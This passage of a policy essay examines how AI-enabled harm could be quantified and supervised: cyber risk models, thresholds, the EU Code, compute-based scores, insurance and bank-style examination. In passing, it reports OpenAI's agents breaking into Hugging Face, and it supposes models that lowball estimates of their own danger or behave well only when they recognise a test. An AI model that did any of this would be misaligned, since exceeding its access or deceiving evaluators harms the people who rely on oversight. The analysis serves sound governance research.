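The experts estimate each factor in two rounds. Each expert first writes down, alone, a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. Nuclear engineers also rely on structured expert judgment when they have few accident records. The process is slow, since a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. It also requires people who understand both AI and the field in question,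 and few people do.

### The ransomware estimate

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They published the full baseline for one of them, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom:

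| Factor | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | |
| Cost per success | $0.8 million | about $0.35 million to $1.9 million |
| Expected harm per year | $102 million | |

(The range for cost adds up separate ranges for the ransom and for recovery.)

The estimate of ten gangs shows how much a baseline can depend on judgment. The researchers started from a rough figure of 700 criminal affiliates who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this kind. They then assumed that 40% of these both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. Published figures for the share of ransomware attacks involving data theft ranged from 30%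 to 96%, partly because the sources measured different things. Using 96% instead of 40% for that share would more than double the number of gangs, and therefore the total.

Small errors in the estimated chance of success at each step also compound. An attack has nine steps that could fail, so an overall chance of 6.4% corresponds to about 74% at each step. If the chance at each step were actually 80%, the attack would succeed 13% of the time.

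The researchers checked the baseline against outside data. It implies that ransomware affiliates collect about $600 million a year in total, and a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments estimated the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The comparison suggests that the baseline is roughly the right size, although several wrong factors could still produce a plausible total.

### What the cyber study found

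Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated how AI would change the ransomware scenario. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat this for the other eight scenarios, so they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce estimates in the roles of five kinds of security specialist. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

The indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The "current" AI in the study dates from October 2025, when the best models solved about 55% of the first set and 12.5% of the second. The language model's estimates implied that AI of this standard raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios:

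| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect a company's payments | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three people | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three people | Phishing to steal logins for resale | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Flooding a bank's systems with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware, smaller company | Higher |
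| About ten professionals | Ransomware, large company | Lower |
| Leading hacking institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| Leading hacking institution | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
| Top state cyber unit | Espionage against a defence contractor | Lower |

The estimates would be higher still for AI that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a supervisor who tracked only attackers' success rates would miss part of it.

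The two decreases may not be real. One explanation in the language model's reasoning was that AI tools could mislead skilled hackers and slow them down, which is possible. But the model's ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, and this alone can lower an average. Suppose 95% of attacks cost $1 million and 5% cost $100 million. The average is about $6 million, but an estimator who overlooks the rare expensive attacks would put it at $1 million, even though the attacks themselves had not changed.

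The spread of the estimates matters more to a supervisor than their direction. For ransomware against smaller companies, the language model's answers gave these totals:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

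The most likely figure roughly doubles from the first row to the second, but the top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. A developer could report $20 million, a critic could report $1 billion, and both figures would be within the range. (The first row's $103 million should not be read as evidence of no increase over the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a simple multiplication and the other is the peak of a simulated distribution.)

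The human experts estimated much larger increases than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their probabilities differed from the model's by only 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The total is the product of three such quantities, so the gaps compound. The model also sometimes predicted less harm from AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense.

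One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The researchers also tested whether experts expressed more uncertainty when their guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one person, so an expert's stated confidence was a weak guide to how much the others would agree.

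Murray and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, and suggest using the results for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. That seems right, because a method that overstates the risk of two scenarios by a factor of ten can still rank them correctly.

### Safeguards and defenders

The cyber study assumes that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities, because determined attackers could get past the safeguards of even the best models in 2025. As a result, two developers whose models had the same benchmark scores would receive the same estimate, even if one had excellent filters and the other had none. The study could account for safeguards by adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets full access to the model.

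*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly multiplies the harm that AI adds by a number for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and a model that anyone can download may count as more, because users can remove its safeguards. If a model would add $80 million of harm with public access and the multiplier for vetted customers were 0.25, limiting it to those customers would reduce the figure to $20 million. This gives a developer credit for caution, but the evidence for the multipliers is the weakest part of the calculation. Anterola and colleagues chose them and their other inputs for illustration.

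SaferAI's model also omits defenders. The researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do, which may be true for a year or two. But companies that lose money to ransomware will eventually spend more on security, and many will use AI to defend themselves. An estimate that holds defences constant will therefore probably become too high unless analysts update it.

### Bayesian networks and bands

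The four factors affect one another, but multiplying them treats them as independent. For instance, if attacks succeed more often, more criminals will attempt them. SaferAI calculates with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item's probability depends on the items leading to it. However, its network leaves out the link between success and the number of attackers.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader network that would represent attackers, defences and the AI model together, rather than follow one attack from start to finish. It would estimate whether the overall risk had crossed a limit. The case study is phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money.

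In an invented example of how evidence updates such a network, analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model substantially helps phishers. With that help, 5% of recipients would fall for a message, and without it 2% would, so the expected rate is 2.9%. The analysts then run a test that a helpful model passes 80% of the time and an unhelpful one 20%. If the model passes, the chance that it helps rises to 63%, and the expected rate rises to 3.9%. A supervisor could see which result changed the estimate and by how much.

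Real incidents can also serve as evidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe a lone criminal with limited skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In SaferAI's baseline, a ten-person ransomware gang succeeds about 13 times a year. The comparison is rough, since the criminal only stole data and the case became known because it was unusual. It still suggests that analysts should raise their estimates of how many attacks a small group can carry out.

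Bayesian networks become unwieldy as they grow. An item with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) ask for less precision. As Murray and colleagues describe it, their method places each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which together give one of ten risk levels. The likelihood comes from three terms:

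P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(misuse causes harm)

The second and third terms are each the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. If the three terms are 50%, 10% and 1%, multiplying them gives the scenario a probability of 1 in 2,000. If each band covered a factor of ten, the scenario would fall in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and it would stay there even if one of the terms were 40% too low. Two analysts are more likely to agree on a band than on a number. But a developer could make a scenario four times less likely without changing its band, or move a scenario near a boundary into a lower band with a tiny adjustment.

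The method also makes assessors less likely to miss a hazard, because they work through a list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and areas of impact instead of starting with a few familiar attacks. However, this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

A supervisor could use bands to sort a long list of hazards and build a detailed model only for the worst. All three approaches depend on expert judgment, so choosing between them would not solve the main problem of how to tell whether the estimates are right.

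### Why nobody can validate the estimates

In a September 2026 workshop paper that drew on a meeting of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues see no way to check models of AI catastrophe against past events, as a flood model can be checked against a century of floods. Nobody can show that a model is accurate until the events it describes have happened, and the model is meant to help prevent them.

Even for cyberattacks, which should be the easiest case because they are common, the harm added by a new AI model could be too small to notice. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If a new AI model added $1 billion a year, the total would rise by 0.2%, far too little to notice. Large predictions are easier to test. A prediction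 that damage would rise tenfold would be wrong if damage hardly changed. A predicted rise in "significant" harm would be much harder to disprove, which is one of the better arguments for using numbers.

As criminals make AI part of their ordinary work, analysts will also find it harder to establish a baseline for crime without it. They may then have to rely on controlled uplift studies, which can test one factor at a time. For example, if experts expected AI to triple novices' success in a laboratory but a trial found almost no effect, analysts could correct their estimate of that factor without waiting for an attack.

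To test its reviewers, SaferAI secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and it shows that he could spot the altered probabilities, not that the nine unchanged ones were right.

Language models can produce estimates cheaply and quickly, and SaferAI expects them to improve. But a developer could end up using an AI model to estimate the danger of a similar one. If the model making the estimate recognised what it was for, it might have a reason to give a low figure. Human experts should at least check a random sample of the estimates.

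Some errors have a predictable direction. Jackson and colleagues note that a set of scenarios covers only part of the possible harm, so its total may be a lower bound. SaferAI's treatment of extreme losses probably also makes its estimates too low, because the experts give ranges for the average attack and may not allow enough for a rare disaster. However, the study's assumptions about safeguards and defenders raise the estimates. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

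The workshop paper suggests building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If all the models rank one safeguard above another, a supervisor can have some confidence in the ranking even if the models' totals differ widely. But comparing them would not reveal a mistake they all share, such as treating skills that tend to improve together as independent. To model the links between ten factors, an analyst would have to consider 45 pairs, and most current models leave these links out.

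There is even less evidence for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method and concluded that they could not justify any estimate. The method therefore works best for frequent financial crime and worst for rare mass-casualty attacks, which are the main reason for supervising frontier developers.

### How a risk threshold would work

A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

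No manufacturer could directly test for failures this rare, so engineers calculate their rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control systems but needs only one, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The manufacturer can feasibly check each system's rate with roughly 300,000 hours of testing without a failure.

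The calculation requires known failure rates for the parts and evidence that the parts fail independently, and AI developers have little of either. Unlike mechanical wear on an aircraft, attackers also adapt to the safeguards and search for a way past all of them at once.

A limit for AI would also need a unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm from an AI system can be very low per interaction but high over a year of use. A limit of one in a billion is strict per flight hour but lax per conversation for a service that handles a billion conversations a day. Annual limits avoid this problem, but they have to apply to the whole industry or allow for the number of companies, because ten developers could each stay just within a limit and together reach almost ten times it.

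Developers' own cyber thresholds are still some way from this. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is the right kind of measure but has no figure attached. The threshold set by Magic, a small AI company, does include figures, such as a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Neither threshold sets a maximum acceptable amount of harm.

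To apply a general limit, analysts have to translate it into limits for the scenarios they can model. Suppose a government allows one developer's models to add no more than $1 billion a year to expected cyber losses, and analysts think a ransomware scenario accounts for 5% of the total. The scenario's share of the limit is $50 million a year. If the risk model predicts losses of $80 million a year without safeguards, the developer's safeguards must prevent at least 37.5% of that harm, and the developer can then test whether they do.

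This is a trigger with a clear response, much like a capital requirement. But suppose the estimate could be anywhere from $8 million to $1.6 billion, a spread like the one in SaferAI's study. The safeguards might then have to prevent anywhere from none of the harm to 97% of it, so whoever chose the figure would in effect decide how strict the requirement is.

A supervisor could settle this in advance by always using a figure near the top of the range, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes as erring on the side of caution. Developers would then have a reason to collect better evidence, since a narrower range would usually mean a lower figure, but also to pick experts who sounded confident or language models that gave low estimates. The supervisor would therefore have to choose the estimators and the scenarios as well as the limit.

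### What the EU Code asks for

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already commit to estimating how likely and how severe each systemic risk from their models is, according to the summary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Systemic risks are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control. The companies also commit to a safety framework meant to ensure that these risks "are acceptable", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

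The Code leaves the choice of method largely to the developer and does not set a limit like aviation's. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the state of the art for risk modelling and that experts have not agreed on what it is.

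The phrase has the advantage of letting the duty become stricter as methods improve, without a new law. For now, it is hard to say what would breach the duty. Ziosi and colleagues report that international standards on risk management accept words and broad bands as well as numbers, and describe risk modelling for frontier AI as still nascent. A developer that rated a risk "very unlikely" could argue that its rivals did no better, and the Commission would have no agreed method to hold it to.

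The Commission could give the phrase a minimum meaning, without choosing a limit on harm, by requiring every developer to model the same few scenarios. Each developer would give the Commission its estimate and range for each factor, with the supporting evidence. If one developer's estimate for an attack was 50 times another's, officials could see whether the difference came from the number of attackers, their chance of success or the cost of the damage, and ask for better evidence on that factor.

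## Basel-style buffers, insurance and money held against AI harm

Risk models rely on expert guesses that are hard to check, so some proposals start from quantities developers already record. Others would put money at stake through a reserve or an insurance policy.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it easily because they know their chips' speed and running time. If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 3 × 10^26 operations.

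*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that compute also tends to rise with capability, and that regulators can measure it early and verify it from outside. This makes it convenient for deciding which developers to supervise. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk then have extra duties.

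Even this modest use needs accounting rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model it used to help train V3. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned versions and models that taught the final one. They would exempt work that only reduces risk, such as testing for dangerous abilities, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. They would also set separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer can trade one for the other, for example by generating text with a model instead of paying people to write it, which costs less but uses more compute.

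Better accounting would still measure only size. Two models trained with the same compute would get the same number, even if one has strong safeguards and anyone can download the other. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out a similar flaw in the EU's test of high-impact capabilities, which taken alone would cover any model among the most advanced, even one with near-perfect guardrails. The paper concludes that a model must also pose an actual systemic risk to qualify. Officials would then need another way to measure that risk.

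### Three scores modelled on bank capital

Mehta proposes three scores for models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the released versions and are mostly unregulated. The proposal starts with compute and adjusts it for how a developer uses the model, much as a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight.

Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could spread:

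Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it has as much freedom to act as the most autonomous system so far, and 1 for reach if it could affect as many people and systems as the most widely deployed model.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

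Cumulative Red-Team Hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Testers with full access to the model's internals get an access weight of 1, while those who can only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would, get 0.2.

The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta applies the scores to an imaginary research agent, Model X, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code on its own. Only about 400 researchers use it, although it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. The developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the estimates are ranges:

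| | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | 1.65 × 10^25 | 3.15 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 |

The top tier begins at 5 × 10^25. The best estimate falls below that, but Mehta uses the highest estimate, which puts Model X in the top tier. This is meant to discourage secrecy, because a developer that reveals less gets wider ranges and a higher score. Here, though, revealing everything about the model's tools might not help. If its autonomy turned out to be exactly 0.70, the highest estimate would be 5.25 × 10^25, still in the top tier. To leave that tier, the developer would also have to narrow the range for reach.

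Model X has had 1,680 hours of testing, but only 588 of them count:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

A top-tier model needs 1,000 and a robustness score of at least 0.75. Model X scores 0.62 because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks.

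The developer must therefore restrict the model's network access to approved destinations and cut it off from the software pipeline until an independent audit. It must also stop adding users or tools and arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier. As in bank regulation, clear triggers lead to set responses. But the weights and limits are illustrative, and Mehta would use a pilot to set real ones.

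### Problems with the formulas

If another company built an agent twice as autonomous as today's best, and a third deployed a model twice as widely as anyone has before, Model X's autonomy and reach scores would both halve even though the model had not changed. Its cautious Effective Compute-at-Risk would fall from 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25, well below the top tier. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, and such a scale does help a supervisor rank models at a given moment. But it is a poor way to decide whether Model X still needs its restrictions, since the model could do as much damage as before.

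The moving scale also weakens the proposed industry-wide alarm. Mehta would tighten every developer's requirements when a Capability Surge Index rose quickly. The index is based mainly on the industry's total Effective Compute-at-Risk, which would stay flat if every company's agents became twice as autonomous with the same compute and reach. The index also includes benchmark trends and tests of dangerous capabilities, which would probably detect such a surge. A simpler remedy would be to score autonomy against a fixed system, such as the best agent of 2026, and let later models score above 1.

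A different problem with multiplying the factors is that one low factor can hide two high ones. A model with Model X's compute, the maximum autonomy and a reach of 0.01 would score only 3 × 10^24. OpenAI's agents would have looked something like this before they broke into Hugging Face, since the company believed they had no internet access. Mehta would set a small minimum reach for highly capable models and rescore a model whenever its reach changed. But the minimum would have to be about 0.17 to put this model in the top tier, which is higher than the best estimate of Model X's reach, and rescoring works only if someone notices the change. A better safeguard in the proposal is that a dangerous result on a capability test can trigger tighter controls immediately, whatever the other scores.

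The testing score also has a weakness, because Model X's developer could make up the missing 412 hours with about 1,370 hours of its own staff's time, which nine people could do in four weeks. An independent tester with ordinary customer access would need 2,060 hours. Each weight is reasonable on its own, but a supervisor would probably want a separate minimum for independent testing with good access.

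Mehta expects developers to game the scores. Standard scoring tables would limit how far a developer could reduce its own figure, much as the output floor does for banks. Outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting. Requirements would depend mainly on results over several weeks or months, so a developer would gain less from doing well on a single day. Skipping tests would gain it nothing, because too few hours of testing would bring stricter controls.

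Mehta defends such rough scores by noting that risk-weighted assets are imperfect too, and that it is useful to make developers document an estimate, tie it to controls and let outsiders review it. The planned pilot would simulate events such as an attempt to steal a model, and measure how quickly people responded and how long the intruder went unnoticed. These exercises would test the response system well, but would not show whether models with higher scores are more dangerous. Until researchers find evidence that they are, the scores are better suited to choosing which models to inspect first.

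### Capital requirements for AI developers

The "buffer" in Mehta's scheme consists of tests and restrictions, whereas a capital requirement would make a developer keep money available to pay for harm.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from a model. A regulator might require a reserve of 5% of that revenue if outsiders had tested the model thoroughly and 30% if they had not, which is $500 million or $3 billion. If the reserve earns 10 percentage points less than the developer could make by investing the money in its business, the larger reserve costs an extra $250 million a year. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to pay for the testing. (Strictly speaking, this resembles a bank's stock of liquid assets more than its capital. A bank uses its capital to fund loans and does not set it aside.)

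Unlike a fine, a reserve affects the developer before anyone is hurt, and the money is there for victims even if the company later goes bankrupt. But officials would need a measure of danger to set the percentages, and AI lacks one. Revenue is also a doubtful base because harm can come from work that earns none, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### The premium as a measure of danger

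With insurance, a company that would have to pay the claims sets the price:

premium = probability of a claim × average payment + costs and a margin for uncertainty

Suppose two developers buy identical policies. The insurer thinks the first has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $2 billion claim and the second a 2% chance. It expects to pay $10 million a year for the first and $40 million for the second, and it will charge them accordingly. A supervisor who saw both premiums would learn how an outsider with money at stake compares the two companies' risk.

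AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites car insurance as a precedent. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. They want accurate ratings because they pay for the accidents, whereas an evaluator hired by an AI developer loses nothing directly if its evaluation is too generous.

Car insurers also have thousands of accidents a year to learn from, whereas an insurer covering AI catastrophes might have ten customers and no claims. If each customer had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, an insurer that charged a tenth of the right price would have a 37% chance of going ten years without a claim. In that case, it would look profitable throughout and could take customers from more careful rivals.

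Insurers have made similar mistakes elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites evidence that some have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to hide information to avoid liability. Others have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. These efforts have to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market, but the article discusses the failures at length.

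Even for ordinary AI agents, past claims may be of little use in setting premiums. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect claims data to go out of date quickly because agents are improving fast. They suggest that insurers use evaluation scores to set premiums, as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins. That is sensible, but flaws in the evaluations would then distort the premiums. For example, a developer would get cheaper insurance if its model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

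Insurers may also know less than the theory assumes. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, but the gap suggests that many underwriters are too optimistic.

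*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a scenario exercise, borrowed from terrorism insurance, in which insurers would all have to price the same severe AI disasters. A supervisor could then at least see how far apart their prices were.

### Mandatory cover and a developers' mutual

Developers can't count on finding this insurance. Allen (2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some big insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, while specialists and start-ups try to offer the coverage they drop.

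Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would cover smaller, recurring losses, and the federal government would backstop insurers against extreme ones.

Trout favours a narrower mandate, limited to the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. This would also make the premium a better measure of danger. If a single policy covered both copyright claims and catastrophes, its price could rise sharply after a lawsuit over books, even though the company's models were no more dangerous. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for. Trout would also stop developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the only company it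 insures, because no outsider's money would be at risk.

The developers could instead jointly own their insurer, an arrangement called a mutual. According to *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026), the mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research.

American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Each operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get, and must also contribute if any other operator has a major accident. According to the newsletter aashishreddy, this shared liability helped create the industry's own safety body, because operators realised they could end up paying for one another's negligence.

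Suppose eight AI developers each promised to pay up to $3 billion if any of them caused a disaster, for a total of $24 billion. If each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster every year, a developer could expect to pay an average of $210 million a year for disasters caused by the other seven, so it would have good reason to inspect them.

But the nuclear scheme spreads the cost of an accident over more than 90 reactors. A single disaster could use up most of an eight-member fund, and an attack that worked on several companies' models could leave many members short of money at once. Competitors may also be reluctant to show one another their incidents, or may all prefer lenient standards. A premium that developers set for themselves is therefore weaker evidence than one set by an outsider. If the mutual bought some reinsurance (insurance for insurers) on the open market, its price would be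 more informative.

### Losses too large to insure

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its October 2026 prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for a company's AI agents by 2030, but only if the insurers work together. They also think society-wide disasters would need special arrangements such as a government guarantee. The botnet attack that Amodei fears could cost hundreds of billions.

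An insurance policy pays only up to a limit, so its premium largely excludes losses above that limit. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, but one disaster would cost $5 billion and the other $500 billion. If both developers have policies that pay up to $5 billion, the insurer expects to pay $50 million a year for each and will charge them about the same. A supervisor comparing the premiums would miss the hundredfold difference in potential losses, which is the difference it would most want to see.

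Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. More than 80% of deployments use models from three companies, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could affect thousands of businesses. An insurer might charge more to cover a popular model than a dangerous one that few people use.

A developer's insurance premium also depends on the damages the law would make the developer pay. The Trump administration wants to use legal liability to enforce AI safety, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) expects disputes over who should pay. If Congress halved the damages victims could claim, premiums would fall without any model becoming safer. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against larger losses unless insurance is mandatory.

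A federal guarantee could cover some losses above the limits of private insurance, but it might not price the risk. The federal terrorism insurance programme, for example, does not charge insurers a premium in advance. If the government did charge a premium for AI coverage, officials would first have to estimate the probabilities of the losses themselves.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests filling the gap with catastrophe bonds, which might attract more private money. For example, investors would put up $1 billion and earn 6 percentage points more than on a safe bond, but would lose everything if a specified AI disaster occurred. That extra return implies a 3% chance of disaster each year if investors want to earn twice their expected loss, or 1.5% if they want four times.

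If investors traded these bonds regularly, the price could change within hours of an incident, which would give supervisors some of the market information that banks provide and AI developers do not. The price would still be a poor guide to the worst outcomes, because investors have no financial reason to worry about a disaster that would make money worthless.

A supervisor could learn more from premiums by requiring every developer to seek quotes for a standard policy, covering the same events up to the same limit, and to report the quotes in confidence. The amounts might all be wrong, but it would be worth inspecting a developer whose quote suddenly doubled while its rivals' stayed the same, or one that insurers refused to cover while covering some of its rivals.

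## Supervising AI developers without an agreed number

American state governments began examining banks in the early 1800s and the federal government in 1863, but the first binding capital ratio came only in 1985. An AI supervisor with only test scores, incident reports and safety cases would be in much the same position as a bank examiner in the 1960s.

### Bank examiners before capital ratios

The early federal examiners had some rules to enforce. National banks issued their own notes, which people used as money, and had to back them by depositing US government bonds with the Treasury. If a bank broke this or another of Congress's requirements, the Comptroller of the Currency could put it into receivership. Receivership was often too drastic a response to a modest breach, because closing the bank would deprive local businesses of credit.

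Examiners therefore relied heavily on persuasion. As Tarullo explains, they could tell an imprudent bank to change its practices even if it had broken no rule. If the bank refused, the Comptroller could not act unless the bank had broken a rule, and then could only close it.

Congress later provided milder penalties. From 1966 regulators could order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice and could remove officials responsible for one. From 1978 they could also impose fines. Their power to approve mergers gave them further influence, because a bank that wants a merger approved quickly has a strong reason to fix whatever its examiners have complained about.

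The results were mixed. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Failures were rare from the 1940s to the 1970s, but not only because of the examiners. Deposit insurance discouraged runs, and the law restricted where banks could operate, what business they could do and how much interest they could pay. Tarullo calls that system reasonably safe but not especially efficient, and it collapsed once other firms competed for the same savers and borrowers. In the 1980s, supervisors let insolvent savings and loan associations stay open while their losses grew.

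Examiners' judgment seems to have worked best when strict rules gave banks few ways to get into trouble. AI developers face no comparable limits on what they build or how fast they grow, so banking's calm decades are weak evidence that judgment alone would be enough for AI.

### CAMELS ratings

In 1978 Congress told bank regulators to examine banks in a uniform way. The regulators created the ratings now known as CAMELS, after the six things that examiners grade: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Usually once a year, examiners score each from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank an overall score on the same scale.

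Examiners set the overall score by judgment rather than by averaging the other scores. A bank with a 4 for management and 1s and 2s for everything else would average about 2, but an examiner who thought its managers were reckless could still give it an overall 3 or 4.

A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance, needs permission to change its directors or senior managers, and has to plan how it will improve. Since 1999, a bank has also needed an overall score of 1 or 2 to share an owner with an investment bank. Regulators can therefore attach legal consequences to a judgment without measuring the bank's probability of failure.

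An AI supervisor could grade a developer's security, testing, safeguards, monitoring and management in the same way. However, CAMELS examiners can check much of their judgment against figures for capital, earnings and liquidity. Most of an AI rating would resemble the management score, the CAMELS component that depends most on the examiner's opinion.

Examiners' standards also change over time. Tarullo cites a study of confidential ratings which found that examiners become stricter after periods of stress and more lenient during expansions, so a bank might get a 2 in a boom and a 3 after a crisis without having changed. An AI supervisor could check for such changes by having new examiners regrade a few old files each year without seeing the original scores.

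SVB's capital ratio looked satisfactory before the bank failed, but in November 2025 the Federal Reserve gave more weight to capital and liquidity in its ratings of large bank holding companies. A company can now count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient", provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory.

### The argument for flexible supervision

If nobody knows which measurement shows that an AI system is too dangerous, a legislature that picks one now will probably pick badly and may take years to correct the mistake. Wills would first give officials information and discretion. They would collect reports and spread good safety practices from one developer to another, and would delay releases or demand changes only if they found serious risks. Governments could write firmer rules later, when they knew more about what to require.

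Supporters of dedicated continuous supervision think the lack of an accepted measure of danger strengthens their case. Nuclear regulators have core damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor's fuel would be badly damaged, but AI has no equivalent, so supervisors need to be able to change what they examine. This flexibility also makes gaming harder, because a developer can prepare for a fixed test more easily than for a question it has not seen.

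Supervisors can also learn a lot about how a company handles risk without knowing how large the risk is. They can find out who has the authority to stop a training run, whether anyone has ever done so, and what happens when an employee raises a concern. If something looks wrong, they can investigate, for instance by trying to repeat a surprising test result.

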